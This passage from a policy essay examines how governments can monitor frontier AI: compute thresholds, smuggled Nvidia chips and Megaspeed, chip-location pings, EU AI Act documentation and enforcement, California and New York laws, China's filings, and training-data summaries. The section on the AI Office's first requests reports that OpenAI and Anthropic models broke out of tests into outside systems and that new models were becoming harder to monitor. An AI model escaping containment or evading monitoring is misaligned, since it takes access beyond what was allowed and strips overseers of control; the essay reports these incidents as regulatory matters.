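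Defenders of thresholds reply that regulators use them only to decide which developers to question. Belfield describes compute as a proxy that leads to closer scrutiny, including tests of the model itself. This is a good answer to the complaint that harmless models exceed the threshold, because the regulator can examine them and leave them alone. It is a weaker answer when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because nobody questions its developer.

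A threshold that works well enough for reporting may be much too unreliable for a ban. If the threshold only triggers a report, a missed model leaves officials no worse informed than they were without the rule. Barnett is concerned with a possible ban on training above a certain size, and a single missed model could defeat the purpose of that ban.

### Chips that disappear from the records

All these methods work better if officials know where the chips are. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which gives buyers there a reason to get them through other countries. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may be missing from the formal records officials normally use to trace them.

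On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had not acknowledged smuggling to China before. Huang blamed a complicated supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to companies that build computers, and the computers then pass through other hands. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him placing the problem with "our customers' customers' customer". He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the export rules.

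Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. Huang testified that computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them. When Nvidia tried to check Megaspeed's equipment, it got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look in every box. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

Other records do not fit well with Nvidia's account. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Malaysian trade data showed that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after the sales ban. Nvidia had also told US officials how many chips Megaspeed bought through hardware partners, and Bloomberg found that this count was 50,000 too low. Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but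 two of them said they had no Megaspeed equipment.

Even if the 17,544 chips were no faster than H100s, together they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 16 days. A gap of this size in the records could therefore hide a training run that EU law would treat as significant.

The trade data show that the chips entered Malaysia, but not that they went on to China. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

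Later in December, prosecutors made more specific allegations that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed, according to *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026). The indictment expands a March 2026 case about the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. One defendant has signed a plea agreement, but no court has ruled on the allegations about Megaspeed. If they are true, the sales records would have misled anyone who used them to find the chips, even though the buyer, product and price were real.

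Known cases do not show how many chips smugglers have moved in total. Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers with $12 million worth of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. That could be a large or tiny share of the chips smuggled through the country, and a rise in seizures could mean more smuggling or better inspections.

### Checking where a chip is

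A government can look for missing chips by tracing shipments, inspecting buildings or checking for a signal from the chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, saw no technical obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers or inspecting data centres periodically. They gave location tracking built into chips their lowest readiness rating, the one for technology without a working prototype.

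Nvidia has since announced software called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether compulsory tracking is feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called it "potentially infeasible", but Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

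One proposed method estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to reply to a message, or "ping", from a trusted server. Only that chip can produce the correct reply, because it holds a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was nearby and not in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres away, as long as nobody had extracted the key.

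However, the chip can respond only when it is switched on. If it does not respond, officials would not know whether it was in storage, broken or in another country, so they would still need someone to inspect stored chips in person.

Congress is considering a bill called the Chip Security Act. The version published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a way of verifying whether exported chips have reached a forbidden destination. An earlier draft listed several possible methods, including on-site audits, pings and certificates from American companies that control the chips. These methods differ greatly in strength, and a certificate from the chips' operator is weak evidence because the operator is vouching for itself.

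The Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a critique by a blogger without legal training. A company that knows the date can move equipment before the inspectors arrive. The bill does not forbid surprise inspections, so much would depend on how the Commerce Department used its discretion.

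It would also depend on staff. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates the cost at $12 million between 2026 and 2031, or about $2 million a year, which would not pay for many inspectors abroad. On the day of Huang's testimony, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills that committee members want in the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

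### Checking who rents the chips

A developer that can't import chips can rent them in another country and use them over the internet. US export law largely did not restrict this until November 2026. The law firm Wiley attributes this to a 2009 BIS decision that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed is suspected of selling this kind of access to Chinese companies. If it did, Chinese developers could have used its chips without the chips leaving Malaysia, and a location check would not have detected this.

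BIS changed its position in a rule that took effect on 19 November. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with.

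An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. At the speed assumed earlier, these would take almost a year to train the 100-billion-parameter model. The rule therefore applies to customers with much less computing power than a leading developer. BIS also adds together data centres that share work over a network, which makes it harder for a customer to stay below the limit by using several sites.

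Once the cloud firm knows who the customer is, it can apply the limit with simple arithmetic. It has the account name and payment details, but it may have to trace ownership through several countries to find the ultimate parent. A customer can also rent through an intermediary or divide its order among unrelated cloud firms, none of which sees the total. US export rules treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, so a company cannot protect itself by not asking. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and it is too early to tell how many will apply.

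BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American companies. Licence applications will give officials a list of intended buyers before the chips leave. The list will help officials find smuggled chips only if someone later compares it with the chips in the data centres.

### What the chips were doing

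Even a complete record of chips and customers would show a project's scale much better than its contents. A bill for 6.25 million chip-hours could cover one large training run, many small experiments or a month of answering customers' questions. Barnett hopes future monitoring will distinguish training from ordinary use without exposing everything a company does, but warns that people may find ways to evade it.

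The bill does not show what was in the training data either. In the formula 6ND, D is only the number of tokens. The 15 trillion tokens could come from licensed newspapers, pirated novels or other models, and the cost would still be $12.5 million. A publisher could not tell from the electricity meter whether a developer had copied its books. Researchers have proposed repeating parts of a training run to check which data went into it, but this would require the data and saved copies of the model as well as the chip records.

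Compute is also an unreliable guide to how a model will behave. The insecure-code experiment that Hadfield describes used only about 6,000 training examples, too few to be noticeable on a computing bill.

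## What must developers record, register and hand over?

A bill for chip time leaves out information such as safety test results and the reasons for releasing a model. Officials can find that information in the developer's files only if someone wrote it down and kept it. A law can require developers to record information, keep it for some years, publish it or send it to a government office, and may require one of these without the others. In the European Union, companies keep most of the paperwork until an official asks for it. California makes companies publish more than they file, while China requires a filing before a service opens to the public.

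### Files, logs and a database for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats AI systems separately from the general-purpose models inside them. It classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is sensitive, such as screening job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. The provider of a high-risk system, the Act's term for the company that puts it on the market, must write technical documentation before selling it. This file describes how the system works, where the training data came from, how the provider selected and cleaned them, how the system performed in tests and how people can supervise it. The provider must keep the file for ten years and give it to a national authority on request. For most sensitive uses, the provider decides for itself whether the system meets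 the Act's requirements.

A high-risk system must also automatically log events while it runs. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act lists what the log must contain: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. For other systems, the provider largely decides the details.

Companies must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Suppose an employer's software rejects an applicant in March, and she complains to the authorities in November. If the employer kept its logs for only six months, the record of what the software did with her application is gone. The inspector can still read the file describing how the system was supposed to work, because that file is kept for ten years.

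Providers must register most of these systems in a public EU database. An entry gives the provider's name, the system's purpose, a basic description of its inputs and logic, and whether it is still on the market. Public authorities that use such systems register too, though police and migration authorities do so in a section closed to the public. The technical documentation isn't in the database, but an official can look up whom to ask for it.

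Companies do not have to do any of this yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments passed in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Lawmakers postponed the rules because compliance was harder than they had expected, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise them. Until the rules apply, a company can sell applicant-screening software in the EU without the AI Act's file, logs or database entry, though data protection law still applies.

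### What the developer of a general-purpose model must write down

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

The provider must keep a technical file on each model and give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. The file includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training process, the type and origin of the data, the number of data points, the training compute and the energy used. The formula 6ND relates the parameters, data points and compute, so an official with the file can check whether those figures agree. The provider must also give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

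A provider that publishes a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence does not have to keep the technical file, unless the model has "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will reach it. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notification may be due before training ends. In the previous section's examples, the model with 200 billion parameters would require a notification, while the one with 100 billion, at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would require only the technical file.

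Providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Most have signed the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which describes one way to comply and includes a commitment to keep model documentation for ten years. The rules for general-purpose models don't require automatic logs like those that high-risk systems will need. If a developer keeps detailed logs for its own reasons but deletes them after a week, the Commission can't obtain them later.

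The Commission also depends heavily on what providers tell it. In November 2026, several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders to complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They want the EU to be able to verify figures such as compute use and test results. A provider that used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP but reported 9 × 10²⁴ would escape these duties, and nothing in its file would look wrong if it had adjusted the other numbers to match.

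### From a question to a fine

The Commission's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, according to its published answer *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It gained stronger tools on 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91 of the consolidated EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for the answer.

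Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself to judge compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the board of member-state representatives, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

Evaluators can get inside access to a model as well as test it from outside. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it among the things an evaluator may need to access, and allows evaluators the same access as the company's employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of the evaluators' work. Otherwise, a company that saw the tests might train the next version of its model to pass them. When it chooses experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over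 at least the past year. The company may object to an expert, but it does not choose the replacement.

If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious harm. A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) dates these procedures to 10 August 2026 and includes a five-year limit for imposing fines.

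Under Article 101, a company can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the substantive rules, ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer and refusing access to a model, so a company cannot lower its maximum fine by withholding evidence of a more serious offence. For high-risk systems, however, the maximum for giving misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, compared with €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, according to EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

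The rule for concealment from the section on taxation gives a rough idea of when these fines would deter a company from hiding documents. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If hiding a document were worth €100 million to it, the maximum fine would be six times the gain, and concealment would lose money on average once the chance of detection passed 1/(1 + 6), or about 14%. The Commission can impose much smaller fines, which would deter concealment only if the chance of detection were higher.

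### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to general-purpose AI (GPAI) providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Providers had found the AI Office very cooperative before the requests, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU.

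Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that one of the two sets of questions, on security, went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they prevented people, or an AI system, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitored use of a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some developers did not receive these questions because they had already been in close dialogue with her officials.

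In the other set, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said it had written to developers that had not published the required form about their training data, or had not answered its informal questions on copyright. This is a sensible place to start, because officials can see that a form is missing without inspecting the developer. But checking for missing forms would not have identified a developer that had published a complete but false one.

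The Commission did not name any of the companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report, describes the letters as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request if a company does not answer, and a company that ignores the second request risks a fine. Article 101 does not mention a second request, so it looks like an extra chance to reply before the dispute becomes more serious.

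So far, the public results mostly concern security. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman pointed out that the EU could, in extreme cases, recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU. Officials would have to establish this before they could recall one.

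The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about these incidents, as the news agency dpa-AFX reported on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. According to Uuk, the Commission asked, among other things, how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

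By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied, and the Commission was still assessing their answers. Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). More than three months after the first letters, the Commission had told Bloomberg only of requests for information in these two cases. It had not announced an evaluation of either company's models under Article 92.

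*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A company could reply that Article 91 covers only information needed to assess compliance, and that no such information exists where the Act does not apply. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission anyway, but if a court later accepted the narrower reading, the Commission would have the least power to ask questions before a model's release, when its developer knows least about what it can do.

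### State laws and a lost federal duty in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters in use for each token to reach that level, so neither example model comes close.

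When a developer releases such a model, it must publish a report with basic facts, including the model's intended uses and restrictions. If the developer and its affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must also publish a safety framework explaining how it deals with catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments for each new model. It may remove trade secrets from these documents, but must keep the full versions for five years.

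Developers give less information directly to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and all covered developers report critical safety incidents. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report certain dangers. It does not require an independent auditor to check the documents. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

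The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company stood to gain $100 million from concealment, a single $1 million fine would not deter it unless the chance of detection exceeded 99%. In practice, the law probably depends more on publicity and employees than on the fine. Journalists, customers and staff can compare a company's conduct with the detailed safety framework it publishes.

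Amendments in early 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027. Its main addition is an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, where large developers must file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners. The office can also make rules, so it could ask for more over time. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

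The federal government briefly had a stronger right to information. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government obtain information from industry for national defence. Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power, so officials could have compared the two kinds of report. But the order did not specify which safety tests developers should run, as Hadfield points out, so two companies' results might not have been comparable. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not completed it when President Trump revoked the order.

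Congress has not enacted an equivalent duty. In December 2025, Trump ordered the head of the Federal Communications Commission to begin considering a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could extend California's duties to the whole country or replace them with something weaker. Hadfield notes that the United States has registration systems for cars, pesticides and medical devices, but still has none specifically for AI.

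### Using a consumer protection law

A government without an AI law can still demand documents from an AI company that may have broken another law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair or deceptive business practices and can compel companies to produce documents and testimony. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) by the news site Axios.

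This approach lets the FTC question executives under oath and compare a company's public promises with its internal documents, without having to decide whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. California's safety frameworks may help, since a company that publishes a safety promise and breaks it may have deceived its customers.

General powers are less suited to routine oversight. The FTC normally acts after it has a reason to suspect a company, so it has no regular industry-wide reports to compare the company's answers with. Companies can challenge its demands, and if one refuses to comply, the FTC needs a court to enforce them. The FTC also receives only the records that companies happened to keep, whereas a law written for AI can require them to create particular records in advance.

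### China's filings before launch

China has the most developed system of compulsory filing. Its registries for algorithms and chatbots, which Hadfield mentions only in a footnote, are closer to licensing than anything in the EU or the United States.

Since March 2022, China has required companies to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Companies file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, within ten working days of starting the service. The filing describes the type of algorithm and includes the company's own risk assessment. The regulator then issues a number, which the company displays on its website or app so users can check that the filing exists.

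Generative AI services that could influence public opinion have needed an additional security assessment since August 2023. The company applies through the regulator's provincial office before opening the service to the public. A 2024 technical standard specified the tests. Staff had to inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training material, and at least 96% had to be acceptable. They also had to test the model with questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of a sample of its answers had to pass.

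Unlike the American order, these tests produce figures that officials can compare across companies. But they measure only what the standard defines as unacceptable, a large part of which is political content. They can estimate how common forbidden content is, but they could easily miss particular material, such as a pirated book. If one document in a million came from a certain publisher, a random sample of 4,000 documents would have about a 0.4% chance of including one.

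The *Financial Times* reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that staff from the local offices of China's regulator tested companies' models with large batches of questions and reviewed their training data. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally or for research, so the regulator may know much less about a company's more capable unreleased model than about its public chatbot.

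| Law | Whom it covers | What officials receive | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for models | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification of the largest models, and other documents on request | The AI Office, when it decides to ask or test |
| EU rules for high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Providers, and public bodies that use the systems | A database entry, and the technical file on request | Mostly the provider before sale, and national authorities afterwards |
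| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Summaries of internal risks, and incident reports | No routine audit, but the attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Largely the same developers as in California | Ownership statements and incident reports | A state office, without routine audits |
| US executive order (revoked in January 2025) | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, and owners of very large clusters | Training plans, security measures, test results and cluster locations | No prescribed tests |
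| China's filing rules | Public services that could influence opinion | Algorithm details, self-assessments and test results | The internet regulator, before launch for generative services |

### A register that customers would have to check

In July 2023, Hadfield, the former California Supreme Court judge Tino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of frontier models. A developer that wanted to offer such a model in the country would report the amount of compute and data used to train it, the number of parameters, the nature and sources of the data, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. Only the government would see the filing. The developer would not have to pass any test, but it could face penalties if the filing was false or incomplete.

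The proposed threshold was just above GPT-4, the largest model at the time. Hadfield explains that its proposers chose this level because officials knew so little about anything beyond it, not because danger begins there, and that they expected to move it as knowledge improved.

Much of this information already appears in the technical files that the EU requires, but a registered developer would send it without waiting for a request. Officials could then compare all the frontier models on the market and notice if one company had tested for a danger that the others had overlooked. Hadfield also hopes a registry would attract and train the experts a future regulator would need.

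Customers would help enforce the rule, because a company that bought access to a model would have to check the model's registration or risk a penalty. Similarly, American employers must check that a new worker may legally work in the country, and banks must check that a business is registered before opening an account for it. The government would not have to find every seller, and a foreign developer that ignored the register would lose its law-abiding business customers.

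Like the furniture maker in Chile that wanted a receipt for its timber, the customer here provides a check on the seller, but a weaker one. A VAT receipt records the amount of the sale, which the buyer knows. A company that buys access to an AI model can confirm that a registration exists, but it can't tell whether the contents are true because it knows nothing about the model's training data or safety tests. Officials would still have to check the filings themselves.

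Registration could also let the government shut off a model. Customers' software might check the register each time it sent a request to the model, and stop if the government had suspended the registration. In Hadfield's example, a developer discovers a dangerous ability that other companies have not yet tested their own models for. Officials could suspend those models while the companies investigated.

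Engineers would have to decide what happens if the register stops responding. If customers' software then refuses to use the model, a fault or an attack on the register could interrupt every business that depends on registered models. If the software keeps using the model, somebody could evade a suspension by blocking the connection to the register. Even a suspension that worked as intended could disrupt hospitals and banks that relied on the model. Officials might therefore hesitate to suspend the most popular models, which are also the ones that could do the most widespread harm.

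Hadfield accepts that the burden on companies has to be weighed against the benefits. The burden on developers looks modest, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model should know how large it is and which tests it ran. The duty on customers would reach far more businesses, though an automatic check would cost each of them little. Frequent updates are a harder problem. A developer could be filing every week if every change to a model needed a new filing, but if only major versions did, the register might describe a model that customers no longer used. The EU's experience with high-risk systems also suggests that a legislature should settle such details before the duty begins, since companies there faced a deadline before they had the standards needed to meet it.

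Some developers could avoid the register without lying. A distilled model may fall well below any compute threshold. The proposal applies to developers that want to offer a model in the country, and a developer that uses a model only internally has no customers to check for a registration. Others might register one model and quietly send customers' requests to another. Hadfield acknowledges that people testing a model through an API have difficulty telling which model answered, and customers would too.

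Models with published weights are the hardest case. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads such a model for its own use should have to check its registration, and suggests that the problem is not pressing because these models are considerably smaller than GPT-4. By training compute, this is no longer true. The largest version of Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost twice Belfield's figure for GPT-4.

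The government could still require developers to register a model before publishing its weights, and would then learn as much about it as about any other model. Websites that distribute models and cloud firms that run them for customers could check the register too, so suspending the registration would make the model harder to obtain. But a business that already had the weights on its own computers could keep using them without the developer, the website or the cloud firm.

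## What do published descriptions of training data tell a regulator?

Some of the letters that the AI Office sent in August 2026 concerned the training data summary, a developer's public description of what it used to train a model. Officials have to ask for the technical file, but anyone can read the summary, which is also meant for authors, privacy groups and researchers. California has required a similar document since January 2026. A regulator can learn from these documents what kinds of material a developer admits to using, but rarely whether it used a particular book or photograph.

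### What the EU form asks for

Developers must publish a summary of their training content by filling in an official template, which the European Commission released nine days before the duty began in August 2025. Developers that publish their weights under an open-source licence must also fill it in, even if they don't need a technical file. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides the form into three parts.

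In the first part, the developer identifies itself and the model, including any earlier model it modified. It ticks the kinds of material it used, such as text or video, and a size range for each. The ranges for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The developer also describes the content in general terms (fiction, press articles, source code), lists the languages and gives the date of the most recent material.

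The second part covers the sources, and the required detail varies greatly between them.

| Source | What the developer must disclose | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Free public datasets | The name of each large one, and a general description of the rest | The names of datasets that make up 3% or less of its public data of that kind |
| Material licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any, and of what kind | Licensors, titles and amounts |
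| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known, and otherwise a description | The names of all the others |
| Web pages it collected | Its crawlers, their behaviour, the dates, the types of site and the top 10% of domains | The other 90% of domains, and all individual pages |
| Data from its users | Whether it used conversations with its models or data from other products, and which products | Amounts |
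| Output of other AI models | The names of models on the market, and information about any others | Amounts |

A crawler is a program that visits websites and copies their pages. A domain is the main part of a web address, such as example.com. Another heading covers everything else, including books the developer scanned itself.

In the third part, the developer explains how it removed illegal material and respected opt-outs. EU copyright law lets companies copy works for data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out, so a publisher needs to know which crawlers to refuse.

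The Commission asks for little information about licensed works, on the grounds that rightsholders signed the contracts and already know their works are used. That is true of a publisher, but an author whose publisher signed on their behalf may not know.

The question about other models' output could help officials who supervise developers based on their computing power. If a developer distilled its model from a stronger one on the market, the summary should name the stronger model, and officials could then look up its records too.

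### What the ranges and thresholds hide

The middle size range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. For a 100-billion-parameter model, the formula 6ND (6 × parameters × tokens) gives 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP at the bottom of that range and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the top, which is too wide a spread to be useful for checking a compute threshold. The top range has no upper limit. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026), a public research project, ticked the top range for its Apertus 1.5 model and voluntarily added that it had used 17 trillion tokens.

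The 3% rule also means that a developer can leave large datasets unnamed. If it took 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, it could leave out the name of any dataset of up to 300 billion tokens. That is equivalent to about 2.3 million novels of 100,000 words, at roughly 130,000 tokens each.

A developer that collected text from ten million web domains would have to list the top million. The list would probably include large newspapers but not a poet's small website. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The ranking depends on the "size of the content scraped", and WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* points out that this could mean file size, tokens or something else. A photographer's site might rank high by file size but near the bottom by tokens.

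A January draft of the template by the AI Office (2025) also asked for the total sizes of the licensed material and the scraped material, and for a separate list of domains for each kind of content. Readers could have seen from the sizes whether a developer licensed a tenth of its text or almost none. The Commission dropped these figures from the final template, which it describes as a balance between openness and trade secrets. Officials can still ask for the technical file, so the omission mainly affects the public.

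### California's twelve topics

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) applies to companies of any size and covers generative AI systems that are open to the public, including those released since 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on its website (Public.law, *Civil Code section 3111*). The summary must cover at least twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the datasets include copyrighted works or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data (PPC Land, 2026).

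On paper, some of this goes further than the EU template, which does not require developers to name the owner of a licensed dataset. But California provides no form, and Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law does not define "high-level". *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the wording was loosened. An early version required "a description" of the datasets. After companies objected that this was difficult and put trade secrets at risk, legislators changed it to "a high-level summary", and later allowed general ranges for the number of data points.

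The three disclosures that Shen and colleagues compare differ greatly in detail. OpenAI posted a short document that names broad categories of data, such as publicly available data and data from partners. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. In it, Google says that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every topic. Without a standard form, a reader can't easily tell whether a missing topic did not apply or the company skipped it.

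California's AB 2013 does not name an agency to enforce it, but the state's attorney general can probably sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine is at least €15 million. California's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce AB 2013, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), so government staff may at least be reading the disclosures.

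### Who published a summary, and when

The EU duty began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could impose fines. That December, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral, which had all signed the Code of Practice, had released new models with only a short passage about their training data. Open Future, a European group that campaigns for public access to knowledge, suspected that each company was waiting for another to go first.

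Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for all published summaries and had found five by 12 January 2026. One was a file about Microsoft's Phi-4 model that looked like a summary but did not have the official title. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

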